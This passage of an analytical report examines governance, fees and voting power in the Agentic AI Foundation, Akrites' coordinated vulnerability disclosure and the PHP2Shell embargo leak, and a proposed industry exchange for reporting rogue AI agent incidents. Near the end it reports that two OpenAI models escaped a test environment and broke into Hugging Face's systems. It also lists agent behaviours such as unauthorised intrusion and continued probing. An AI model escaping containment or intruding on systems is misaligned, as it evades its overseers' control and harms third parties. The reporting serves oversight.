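| Silver, 5,000 or more staff | $75,000 | $95,000 | May nominate people for committees |
| Silver, 2,000 to 4,999 | $40,000 | $55,000 | Same |
| Silver, 500 to 1,999 | $20,000 | $35,000 | Same |
| Silver, 100 to 499 | $10,000 | $20,000 | Same |
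| Silver, under 100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Same |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | Free | No vote and no board seat |

A 50-person AI safety company new to the Linux Foundation would therefore pay $10,000 a year, split equally between the two memberships. If a corporation with 5,000 staff bought the company, it would pay $95,000, because AAIF counts the employees of the ultimate parent company. To take part in choosing the Gold representative while independent, the company would have to pay $220,000, 22 times its $10,000 Silver price.

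A frontier lab in AAIF's Platinum tier pays a total of $370,000 if it holds the cheapest Linux Foundation membership that AAIF accepts. If it held a $500,000 Platinum membership in the Linux Foundation instead, it would pay $850,000. A lab that applied now could not get a Platinum seat in AAIF and would pay $220,000 for Gold.

Besides seats, the higher tiers give members access and publicity. Platinum members can attend private advisory sessions with the Linux Foundation and submit up to six posts a year to AAIF's blog, compared with four for Gold and two for Silver. Gold members get an annual strategy meeting with AAIF's leadership and early access to some of its reports. Silver members get quarterly office hours with the leadership. Members of all three paid tiers have a place on the outreach committee, which handles marketing.

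### Eight votes out of nine

The charter should settle how many votes each tier has, but the Agentic AI Foundation does not appear to have put it on its website. The site's index lists pages for the board, the Technical Committee and the members, but none for the charter. According to the membership page, all benefits are subject to the charter. OpenSSF publishes its charter as part of its participation agreement.

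*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), an AAIF announcement, describes a board of eight Platinum company representatives and one representative of the Gold members, Zhong Wu of Shopify, who joined in January. Nalley, who works for AWS, became the board's chair that February. If each of the nine has one vote and nobody else votes, the Platinum members hold 89% of the votes.

The charter may provide for more Gold seats as the tier grows. OpenSSF's formula gives general members one seat for every ten members, up to three. Under that formula, AAIF's Gold members would now have three seats, and the Platinum share would fall to 73%. The Platinum members would keep a majority unless the board had at least eight non-Platinum votes.

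AAIF's voting thresholds are also unclear. If the nine-member board decides ordinary business by simple majority, five Platinum members can pass any ordinary motion, and the Gold representative's vote matters only when the Platinum members split four to four. Some Linux Foundation funds require two-thirds of the whole board to amend their charters. Under that rule, an amendment at AAIF would need six votes, which the Platinum members could also supply alone.

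The listed benefits of Silver membership do not include a board seat. But Nalley wrote that Silver participants joined the Platinum companies' regular meetings in the first months, so they have had a chance to speak.

### The Technical Committee

Other Linux Foundation funds use a technical council to balance the paying members on the board. The Agentic AI Foundation's board instead gave every seat on its Technical Committee to Platinum members, one per company. In the foundation's mid-2026 list, the chair worked for Anthropic and the co-chair for Microsoft.

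The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for applicants, a project needs votes from five of the committee's eight members, a majority of the full membership, so an absence in effect counts as a vote against. The board then gives final approval. On the numbers above, eight of the board's nine voters work for the same companies as the committee's members, so the board would be unlikely to reach a different result if the committee had unfairly favoured or opposed an applicant.

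The procedure has some safeguards. Applicants do not have to be members, and a company that donates a project gets neither a membership nor a board seat. The committee must explain a refusal in public comments, and a project can reapply after three months if it has made progress. The committee meets every two weeks and is much more open than the boards of most Linux Foundation funds, because anyone can attend as an observer or watch the recording.

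Linux Foundation funds commonly reserve their main offices for top-tier members. The LF AI & Data Foundation (2024), an older fund for AI and data projects, allows only Premier members to run for chair and treasurer, although General members also have board representation. But a fund can share its technical votes more widely. The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance (PQCA) caps its Premier members at seven seats on its technical council. Under PQCA's *TAC Charter*, the council also selects a voting member from academic or research nominees, and technical projects can appoint their own members. AAIF's committee list includes no project or university representatives.

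### Growth in 2026

AAIF started with 49 members and had 305 by late October. The launch figures below come from It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*, and the later ones from AAIF's quarterly announcements.

| Date | New Gold | New Silver | New Associate | Total members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | 18 | 23 | None reported | 49, including 8 Platinum |
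| February 24, 2026 | 18 | 79 | 0 | 146 |
| May 18 | 4 | 27 | 12 | 190 |
| August 13 | 3 | 33 | 21 | 247 |
| October 22 | 7 | 33 | 18 | 305 |

AAIF's membership figures contain small discrepancies but still show very fast growth. Adding May's 43 new members to the February total gives 189, one fewer than AAIF reported, and the October announcement lists 60 new members in its summary but 58 by tier. Nalley wrote that the 97 companies that joined in February were more than double the number that joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in its first six months.

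The February group included JPMorgan Chase, American Express, Huawei and Lenovo at the Gold level (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Stripe and GoDaddy followed in May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo joined in August. Banks and payment companies have an obvious interest in how an agent proves that its owner authorised a purchase.

If no Gold members have left, there are now about 50. At list prices, they pay a total of $10 million a year, the eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million, and the roughly 195 Silver members pay at least $1 million. The Platinum tier therefore supplies at most about a fifth of the dues but apparently holds about nine-tenths of the board's votes. Discounts could change these figures somewhat, but only very large ones would reverse the comparison.

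Votes in AAIF are therefore not proportional to fees. A Platinum member pays 1.75 times as much as a Gold member but gets a whole seat rather than roughly a fiftieth of one. At the launch, the Gold members already paid more in total, $3.6 million against the Platinum members' $2.8 million. The eight Platinum companies' advantage comes mostly from having joined at the start, when the seats were available.

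### Whether the seats buy influence

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has advertised influence as a benefit of membership. In spring 2026, its *Members* page offered Platinum members "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects" and full voting rights on key policy decisions. The current page offers "direct input" on strategy, project approvals and policy, and leaves out the budget. The change may be only in tone, since the guaranteed seats remain.

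It is harder to show that Platinum members have used their position to get decisions the other members would have opposed. There seems to be no published count of committee or board votes. At least four of the six projects AAIF hosts came from Platinum members: the three founding projects and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol created by Google that lets agents from different companies communicate. This may mean the committee favours its own members' work, or simply that large companies write much of the software other people want to use.

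The remaining two, agentgateway and Agent Router, manage the traffic between agents, models and tools. The committee accepted both despite this overlap, which suggests it was not trying to protect one favoured product.

Eligibility to chair the foundation's working groups has gradually widened. The board created seven groups in early 2026, on subjects such as security, agent identity and regulation, to draft proposals for the board and the Technical Committee. Members of every tier can take part. Nalley writes in one sentence that a Platinum member chairs each group, and in another that the chairs come from the Platinum and Gold tiers. Yaron Schneider of Diagrid, a Gold member, chairs the workflows group, so the second statement is right for at least that group. Under the current membership benefits, Silver members can also be chairs.

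Eligible members did not necessarily find it easy to contribute. Pineda (2026) admitted in *A Stronger Voice*, an article on AAIF's website, that for many members the route from wanting to contribute to doing so had "stayed foggy". The article encouraged them to lead groups and propose new ones. A large company can assign an employee to learn how an unfamiliar organisation works, but a 50-person company may not be able to afford that.

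### The 2016 dispute over individual members

Critics of the Linux Foundation have made a broader version of this complaint for years. Until January 2016, individual members, who paid $99 a year, elected two of the foundation's directors. The board then amended the bylaws to end this right. The bylaws still allowed directors from outside the corporate membership tiers but did not require them.

Some critics suspected that the board wanted to keep out Karen Sandler, who had said she would stand. She ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity funding a lawsuit that accused VMware, a Linux Foundation member, of violating Linux's licence. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, said the change brought the way it recruited community directors into line with other organisations. The timing looked bad, but it doesn't prove that the critics were right.

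Two directors could never have outvoted the corporate ones, but they could have asked awkward questions and told other people what the board was considering. Individual members lost that representation because their right to it depended on bylaws that other people could amend. AAIF's Gold members are in a similar position if, as in other Linux Foundation funds, the board can change the charter with the host's approval.

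### The case for paid tiers

Defenders of the model reply that MCP's maintainers, not the board, still decide what goes into the protocol. Other Linux Foundation funds, such as the blockchain fund LF Decentralized Trust (2024), also leave technical decisions to their projects.

This is a good defence as far as MCP's specification is concerned. Bloomberg could pay Platinum dues for ten years without gaining a maintainer, and would do better to assign engineers to the protocol if it wanted to shape it. Anthropic's position in MCP is strong because it created the protocol and employs both lead maintainers. Money still matters there, but through salaries, and a company could gain that kind of influence without joining AAIF.

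The defence does not cover decisions that belong to the fund. The board chooses what to spend on, and it decides with the Technical Committee which projects get AAIF's name and support. Two competing projects may both keep full technical control, but the one that AAIF admits will also be supported by staff and conferences.

Those staff are the other part of the defence. AAIF has an executive director, Mazin Gilbert, and a team that runs events, helps applicants prepare their presentations and has launched a professional certificate in MCP. Without dues, much of this work would probably fall to employees of whichever company cared most about a project, and they would have more reason to favour that company. However, the eight Platinum members dominate the board of the organisation the staff answer to, so the staff are more clearly neutral among those companies than between them and everyone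 else.

Nalley credits the arrangement with an early success, the first official MCP extension. MCP Apps, released on January 26, 2026, lets a tool show an interactive display, such as a dashboard or a form, inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all adopted it, so developers can now build one version for all of these products. The extension appeared seven weeks after AAIF's launch and built on earlier work by OpenAI and a community project, so the new governance probably explains only part of this success. Still, two close rivals agreed on something that benefits smaller developers.

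### How the fees compare

AAIF has the highest top membership fee of the four coalitions that publish or have published their prices. The AI Alliance figures come from its trade association's older price list.

| Coalition | Top tier | Cheapest company rate | What the top tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIF | $350,000 | $5,000 | A board seat and, in practice, a Technical Committee seat |
| OpenSSF | $250,000 | $5,000 | A board seat |
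| AI Alliance | $75,000 | $1,250 | A seat on the programme steering committee |
| CoSAI | $70,000 | $2,600 | A seat on the technical steering committee |

CoSAI is the most useful comparison because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sponsor it too, and there they accept the same single vote as dozens of small security companies. They may feel they have more to lose from being outvoted at AAIF, because it hosts protocols that their products depend on, while CoSAI mostly publishes advice that its sponsors can ignore. AAIF also handles far more money, and companies that provide large sums usually expect some control over the budget. But this second reason also applies to the Gold members, who accepted much less control.

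### A capped tier and open membership

The Linux Foundation's antitrust policy requires it to offer membership on reasonable terms to every qualified applicant. AAIF appears to comply, since its members include Alibaba and Huawei, which compete with several of the Platinum companies, and Mistral AI, a French model developer that joined at the Silver level. But the policy does not limit how many votes one group of members may hold, or require the Linux Foundation to keep every tier open.

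Open membership reduces antitrust risk because outsiders can join and object before the group harms them. This protection is weaker if outsiders can join only in tiers without enough votes to win. In *Allied Tube*, the steel companies had to pack a meeting to defeat plastic conduit, whereas eight companies with a permanent majority would not need to recruit anyone. If they rejected a rival's project for commercial reasons, the rival could point out that it could not have bought an equal vote at any price.

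Such a claim would probably fail today, because a rejected project can stay on GitHub or find another host, and its owner can still build products that use MCP. The risk would increase if customers began to require AAIF's approval before buying. In spring 2026, the listed benefits for Gold members included early access to "conformance programs", which test whether products follow a standard correctly, but these programs are not on the current list. If a conformance mark became commercially important, early access for companies that pay $200,000 would be hard to reconcile with the antitrust policy's rule on offering essential information to non-members.

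A second drawback of the cap is that a small group of competitors can meet without the other members, at leadership summits and private sessions reserved for Platinum members. The antitrust policy applies to those meetings too, but the other members would not be there to notice a breach.

The balance of votes could also affect legal protection. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act limits damages for bodies whose standards process is open and balanced. MCP's public process for changing its specification might meet that test more easily than AAIF's board, but both would need evidence that no single set of interests controls the result.

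### Members without a vote

A fair number of civil society groups, universities and governments have joined AAIF, nearly all as Associates. Those that joined in May included Consumer Reports, the U.S. Army, Sandia National Laboratories and the government of New South Wales. The Center for Democracy & Technology, Stanford University and the physics laboratory CERN joined in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). Mozilla and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, joined in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

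AAIF associates can join working groups and propose new ones, but they have no vote and no representative on the board. OpenSSF, by contrast, gives its nonprofit members a board representative. Some public agencies may prefer AAIF's arrangement, since an official who voted in a trade association could face questions about conflicts of interest. Consumer groups have less reason to avoid voting.

A few nonprofits have joined as paying members. The Gates Foundation became a Gold member in October, so it can nominate a candidate for the shared board seat. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, joined as a Silver member in February. The 2026 announcements do not appear to include any university group or institute that mainly does technical research on severe AI risks.

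That absence matters because some of the issues AAIF handles affect people who will never join it. Nalley describes an attack that tricks a user into giving an outsider access through MCP. Older systems reduced this danger by making developers register each application in advance, but MCP connects programs that have had no previous contact. The working group on identity and trust is looking at how agents should prove whom they act for and when a person should stay involved. Stricter checks would protect the public but make agents slower and harder to sell. The Platinum companies may well choose strict checks, since fraud would damage their products too, but they would be weighing other people's losses against their own sales.

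AAIF could copy the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance and give an academic researcher a vote on its Technical Committee. The Platinum members would still hold eight of the nine votes, and five would still be enough to admit a project. The researcher could at least ask the committee to explain its reasons in meetings that anyone can watch.

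## Akrites and confidential vulnerability work in an open foundation

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched on June 25, 2026, is a joint effort to fix flaws in widely used open source software before attackers can exploit them. It has to do most of its work in private, unlike the Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee, whose work anyone can watch. In its announcement, the Linux Foundation (2026) listed about twenty founding organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Citi and JPMorganChase. Alpha-Omega agreed to provide seed funding.

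### More flaws than maintainers could fix

For much of 2025, maintainers complained that AI-written security reports were mostly worthless. The founder of curl stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 because so many were bad. Then the models improved. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect and now also Akrites' chief technology officer, told TFiR in *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours* that the reports got much better in January or February and were almost as good as an experienced researcher's by summer. That spring, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI followed with similar programmes. Some organisations soon had long lists of flaws in other people's software and no good way to report them.

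OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August it was getting roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May. Different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

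Fixes have not kept up with the flaws being found. Varun Badhwar, who runs Endor Labs, said in the launch announcement that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated flaws found in recent months. Endor Labs sells security products and is a founding member of Akrites, and Badhwar did not explain how the company arrived at the figure. Some of the flaws were also so new that a fix could hardly have been ready. The true share of patched flaws may be much higher, but the OpenSSL and Linux accounts point to the same backlog.

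The Akrites founders' *Open Letter* argues for working together because dozens of companies scanning the same library overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports, and each company that knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely. In 2022, OpenSSF planned a shared incident response team for much the same purpose. Robinson told TFiR that the plan did not go ahead because the problem seemed less pressing then.

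### From a report to a public fix

Akrites uses coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. CERT/CC, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, describes the process in its *CVD Guide* as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

Suppose a bank's AI tool finds a flaw in a free library that thousands of programs use to open image files. The bank sends a private report to Akrites' security incident response team, which appears to be the successor to the team OpenSSF proposed. Under OSS-SIRT's *Security Policy*, the team should acknowledge a report within two business days and make an initial assessment within ten.

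The team then checks that the flaw is real and looks for duplicates, since four other companies may have described it in different words. Akrites is adapting VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC developed in 2020, and adding language models to match duplicates and draft patches. Robinson said in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) that he had received thousands of reports by August and that about 30% were duplicates.

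Next, the library's maintainers get one report instead of five. Perron (2026), who directs the response team, wrote on a public security mailing list that Akrites would not forward "generic findings". By default, the team will validate and merge the reports and prepare a patch before disclosing anything. Perron also said the team would try to involve maintainers early in writing the fix and would use the existing reporting channels of larger projects. Preparing a patch before disclosure conflicts a little with involving maintainers early, because a maintainer who first hears of a flaw when the patch is finished has less work to do but also less say in how to fix it.

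The maintainers and the team finish and test the patch under embargo. Linux distributors, which package thousands of open source programs for their users, need time to prepare their own versions. They have a private mailing list for this, the distros list. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, explained that projects contact the list only after they have fixed a flaw, so it covers just the last of Akrites' four stages. He hoped Akrites would use the list instead of creating another one, and Perron replied that the team was already looking into it.

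It is less clear when the operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids, get the fix. Attackers can use AI to quickly compare the old and new code, identify the flaw and build an attack. Akrites therefore intends to measure its success by how many systems have installed a patch, not by how many patches it publishes. JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wants a mechanism that gets fixes to operators before attackers can turn a disclosure into an attack. But under OSS-SIRT's policy, the patch and the full advisory come out together on the day of public disclosure. "Distribute" comes before "Disclose" in the policy's nine phases, so somebody may get the fix early, though perhaps only the distributors.

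Public disclosure is the last step. The team plans for it within 90 days of the report, or sooner if a fix is ready.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Akrites labels its information with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which security teams worldwide use to mark how widely a document may be shared. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not Akrites' own rules.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
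|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | An unfixed flaw and a working attack on it |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know (a "strict" version excludes clients) | A notice to a bank that an urgent fix is coming |
| TLP:GREEN | The security community, but not the public | Advice on recognising attempted attacks |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The final advisory |

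OSS-SIRT handles embargoed reports as TLP:RED until disclosure. Read strictly, that label stops an engineer on loan from a bank from telling colleagues at the bank about the flaw, even if the bank's own systems are exposed. This makes leaks less likely and prevents members from getting a private head start. The rule may be hard to follow, because the engineer would have to stay silent at work while the bank's servers remained vulnerable.

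A TLP label is a convention with no contractual force. Red Hat, an Akrites founder, also treats embargoed reports as TLP:RED and does not ask for a non-disclosure agreement. The main sanction for a leak is usually that others stop trusting the leaker with new reports. Some open source projects have more detailed rules. CNCF TAG Security's *Embargo Policy*, a template for cloud software projects, forbids recipients from even hinting at what they know. Anyone who accidentally discloses information must tell the project exactly what they disclosed and to whom.

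The software that analyses the reports could leak them too. Robinson told TFiR that his team preferred open-weight models, which it can run itself without sending confidential findings to a shared service. He acknowledged that the most advanced commercial models were better at combining several flaws into one attack.

### Members, money and results

Akrites has three membership tiers, called Associate, General and Premier. Poireault reports that every member must pay a fee and provide between one and ten engineers. By the estimate in OpenSSF's 2022 plan, even one full-time engineer would cost more than OpenSSF's top membership fee. A small company could find it harder to provide an engineer than to pay the Akrites fee.

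Akrites does not appear to have published its charter, its fees or its rules on who sees a report and when. Outsiders can't tell who decides that a package is "critical", who may end an embargo early, or whether Premier members see more than Associate members do. The response team has described its process as open to review, but the part that matters most to competitors and maintainers is still largely not public.

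Akrites also has little to show yet. In August the team had a first draft of its tools and was bringing in members' experts to test the tools' security. It planned to start accepting automated reports in September and eventually to release the platform as open source. Akrites does not seem to have confirmed the September launch since, or to have published how many flaws it has helped fix. Five months is too soon to expect many results, but nobody can yet say whether Akrites has improved on Endor Labs' 5%.

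Akrites also has competition, some of it from its own founders. In May, IBM and Red Hat launched Project Lightwell, backed by $5 billion, to secure the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use. Chainguard, which sells secured builds of open source software, announced its own project, Athena, in mid-June. Akrites has promised fixes only for the latest version of an abandoned package, so companies running older versions may still need to pay for fixes. If its founders send their best findings to their own programmes first, Akrites will not be the "single, trusted place" that the Linux Foundation advertised.

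### Early access and the rule on non-members

Akrites charges dues by tier, as the Linux Foundation's directed funds do, so the foundation's 2007 antitrust policy probably applies to it. The policy includes a rule on offering information to non-members on reasonable terms if they would be at a significant disadvantage without it.

Knowing about a flaw early is valuable. If a Linux distributor with engineers on the Akrites response team can start preparing its update six weeks before the public advisory, its customers will be safe on the first day, while those of a distributor outside Akrites will not. The first distributor could use that as a selling point. On a literal reading, the foundation would have to offer the same warning to the second distributor, and then to every bank, hospital and hosting company that could show a similar disadvantage. With so many organizations informed, the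 flaw would hardly be secret.

Akrites could avoid the conflict in two ways. It could let members' engineers see a report only to fix it, forbid them to use it for their employers, and release the fix to everybody at once. Or it could give early access based on what an organisation does instead of whether it pays, as the distros list does. It might require a non-member to name a contact and promise to keep the embargo, which seems reasonable, but it would seem unreasonable to require a hospital to lend an engineer.

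Robinson's stated aim is closer to the first approach. He told TFiR that everyone who uses a package should get the fix as quickly as possible once the flaw becomes public. If Akrites works that way, it probably satisfies the rule. A paid head start would break the rule. The commitment to infrastructure operators could become a paid head start if the operators that get help are mostly members, such as Citi and Vodafone.

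A company left out would have trouble enforcing the rule, because the policy disclaims any duty beyond what antitrust law requires. While CISA 2015 remains in force, it exempts much of this kind of sharing from antitrust law.

Governments may want early access as well. The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, in July, and Robinson said Akrites was in talks about it. He has also briefed EU officials and been speaking to Japan and several other countries. An intelligence agency could use an unfixed flaw to break into foreign systems, so maintainers have good reason to ask which agencies, if any, will see reports before a fix exists. Robinson spoke of sharing information globally as issues become public, which would avoid that risk.

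### Maintainer of last resort

Some important packages have no maintainer. For these, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish a fix itself. It also plans to look for an organisation willing to support the package in the longer term.

This part of the plan has most worried open source developers. In a mailing list message that Perez (2026) quotes, Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux developer, predicted that if volunteers did not fix their software "fast enough", Akrites would copy the project and declare itself the new maintainer. He thought the companies should instead have given maintainers the financial support they had lacked for twenty years. Perez, who works on Debian, asked where Akrites had announced any such plan.

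Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the role applies only where a critical package has no active maintainer. The launch announcement supports this and also promises that fixes will go back to each project "on maintainers' terms".

Wheeler's reply answers what Schwartz wrote, but Akrites does not seem to have defined "active". A volunteer who answers email once a month, or who refuses AI-written reports on principle, could look inactive to a company with an urgent flaw. Commenters on the forum Hacker News asked how Akrites would treat maintainers it could not reach, according to The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response*. Open source licences already let anyone publish a modified copy, so Akrites needs no permission for that. Control of the original package name matters more, because most users automatically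 download updates under it. GitHub, Sonatype and the Rust Foundation, all founders of Akrites, help run the repositories that distribute packages. They could get a fix to users very quickly, which would help when a maintainer has disappeared. Maintainers who are still around have a fair reason to want written rules for how that power is used.

A patch that comes with a 90-day deadline and the backing of Google and Microsoft puts some pressure on a volunteer maintainer, even if it is well tested and politely submitted. But the maintainer would have received the report anyway, probably several times and without a patch.

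### The PHP leak of October 2026

The emergency fixes for PHP show how an embargo can fail. About 70% of websites whose server-side language is known run on PHP (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Researchers had found two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, said close to 100 vendors were preparing fixes in secret (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*).

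| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 16 | One of the researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming; Chainguard finds the same issue on its own that night |
| October 17 | Chainguard receives the full details; attackers make the first known attempts |
| October 20 | A forum user posts the flaws' identifiers and the range of affected versions |
| October 21, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
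| October 21, 14:00 UTC | The coordinated release |

The forum post told attackers where to look, though not how to exploit either flaw. Security agencies in Britain and the EU issued urgent warnings before a fix was available. The person who posted it later said they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Hints about an embargoed flaw can easily reach people who never agreed to the embargo and so aren't bound by it.

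Barnes writes that the PHP team had already moved the release up a day because of the leak, but Poireault presents October 21 as the scheduled date and October 22 as the forum user's mistake. Both could be partly right if the user was repeating an earlier schedule.

Chainguard's early release was deliberate. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that much of the news was already public, and that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once attacks begin. Adermann replied that the vendors had seen only probing, not a successful attack, and that Chainguard had acted without consulting the PHP team. Lorenc said he notified the disclosure group immediately.

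Other reports partly support Lorenc's account of the facts. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), so somebody outside the group may have known about them well before the forum post. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, found that mass activity began only after the official release. Chainguard's users gained about six hours of protection, but a fixed build shows a skilled reader where the flaw was, so everyone who depended on a slower distributor faced six more hours of risk. Barnes adds that somebody is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

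Akrites does not appear to have been involved in the PHP disclosure. But Chainguard helped found Akrites, which Lorenc praised in June as "one coordinated way to fix vulnerabilities upstream". The episode suggests that a member's public commitment to coordination doesn't determine what it will do once it believes attacks have begun. Akrites needs a rule on what evidence is enough to end an embargo and who decides, and it should probably publish that rule before its first emergency.

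### Are these flaws secret at all?

Chainguard said it found the PHP flaw by giving a frontier model a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and had a result the same night. When Akrites launched, Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, had argued that a flaw a language model can discover is not really secret, because other people can discover it the same way. He added that treating it as a secret might only delay the fix.

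One person who replied to Corbet agreed and proposed publishing every flaw as soon as it was found, along with a rough patch. Another disagreed, saying that once the easy flaws are gone, a model finds serious ones only with careful guidance from someone who knows the project. A third thought a short private period was useful because maintainers could use it to check for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code.

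The evidence partly supports Corbet. Akrites' 30% duplicate rate and the repeated reports to the Linux kernel show that separate teams often find the same flaws. The Chainguard example is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a researcher had already told the company that something was coming in PHP, and knowing where to look is a large part of the work. Immediate publication also has drawbacks. In October, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on six Linux flaws that became public, one with a working attack and no fix yet merged into Linux.

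Corbet's argument therefore supports short embargoes better than it supports having none. Robinson himself told TFiR that defenders may now have only hours before someone else finds what a public model has found, so a 90-day target looks long for any flaw that a simple prompt can uncover. A deadline is still better than keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers had known about the bug for two years.

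Open source projects kept vulnerabilities confidential long before Akrites. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to set up private patch development and a list of people who may know about a flaw early. An open foundation can host such work because the secrecy is short and ends with a fix that anyone may inspect and install, including the companies and volunteers who were not told. Competitors have little reason to object, since the fix will soon protect them too, provided nobody has sold early access to information about the flaw.

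## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its proposed incident exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that NVIDIA brought together in July 2026, has proposed a confidential system for reporting and learning from incidents in which an AI agent breaks into a computer it was never meant to reach. These incidents may leave nothing to patch, unlike the software flaws that Akrites keeps secret until a patch is ready. The proposed system is still a draft, and it depends on companies being willing to describe their own failures.

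### From NVIDIA's coalition to a Linux Foundation project

NVIDIA and 36 other organisations announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026. Its members build and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. It is separate from the AI Alliance, although IBM belongs to both. The launch came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, one of the new alliance's founders.

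The other founders include Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palantir, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reports that the alliance had more than 120 members by August 4, with Amazon and Visa among the newest.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent at the launch, and Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, found no clear explanation. In late October, the enlarged list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* still included none of them, nor Meta. The list does include Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, and several smaller model developers, such as Mistral, SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

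The three companies may have stayed out because of the alliance's politics. NVIDIA's launch post argues against blanket restrictions on open frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed ones. But Microsoft and Amazon joined even though they sell closed models too. The three absent companies are not avoiding the Linux Foundation, since all of them helped found both Akrites and the Agentic AI Foundation.

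NVIDIA's list of members' contributions to the alliance includes tools that members have donated or offered to other organizations. Cisco had already donated Project CodeGuard to CoSAI in February, and Hugging Face has offered Safetensors, a safer file format for model weights, to the PyTorch Foundation. The list is therefore better evidence of what members have released than of what the alliance controls.

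NVIDIA handed responsibility for the alliance to the Linux Foundation on September 2, according to The Stack. The Linux Foundation (2026) issued its own press release on September 14. The alliance's website now carries the foundation's banner, and companies join through the foundation's enrolment system.

The foundation was a founding partner and described its role as giving competitors a neutral place to work together. But it is less neutral about open models. A week before the launch, it signed an open letter in their favour with Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others, and it has urged policymakers to treat them as "defensive assets". A developer of closed models might reasonably ask whether the foundation would judge failures in closed and open models by the same standard.

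### The dispute over the charter

The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed reporting rules for the industry eight days after its launch, before it had published any rules for its own governance. The Cloud Security Alliance criticised it as a standards body without a charter. The Cloud Security Alliance has an interest in the matter, because it publishes its own guidance on AI security and sits on CoSAI's technical steering committee. But its criticism was fair in August, because the new alliance was inviting companies to design a channel for sharing information that could embarrass them without having settled who would run the channel.

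The move to the Linux Foundation addresses part of the complaint. The alliance now has an established legal host, and its website links to the foundation's general policies, including the 2007 antitrust policy. The alliance therefore has antitrust terms, although they were not written with AI incidents in mind.

The rest of the complaint still seems to stand. The alliance does not appear to have published a charter, a list of dues or the names of a governing board. Its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites companies to enrol but does not list prices or voting rights. A charter may exist in the paperwork that new members sign, but companies cannot read it before deciding to join, whereas they can read OpenSSF's.

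### What members would report

The proposed system is called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat drafted the proposal with other members, and the alliance published it on August 4 as a request for comments (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). The drafters want AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part.

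According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system:

- enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

The rules would apply equally to open and closed models. They would also apply to accidents, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Under the draft, if an agent attacked a real server that it mistook for part of a simulation, the mistake might explain the incident, but the operator would still have to report it. This is probably the draft's most useful clause, because a company whose test went wrong would be likely to offer that excuse.

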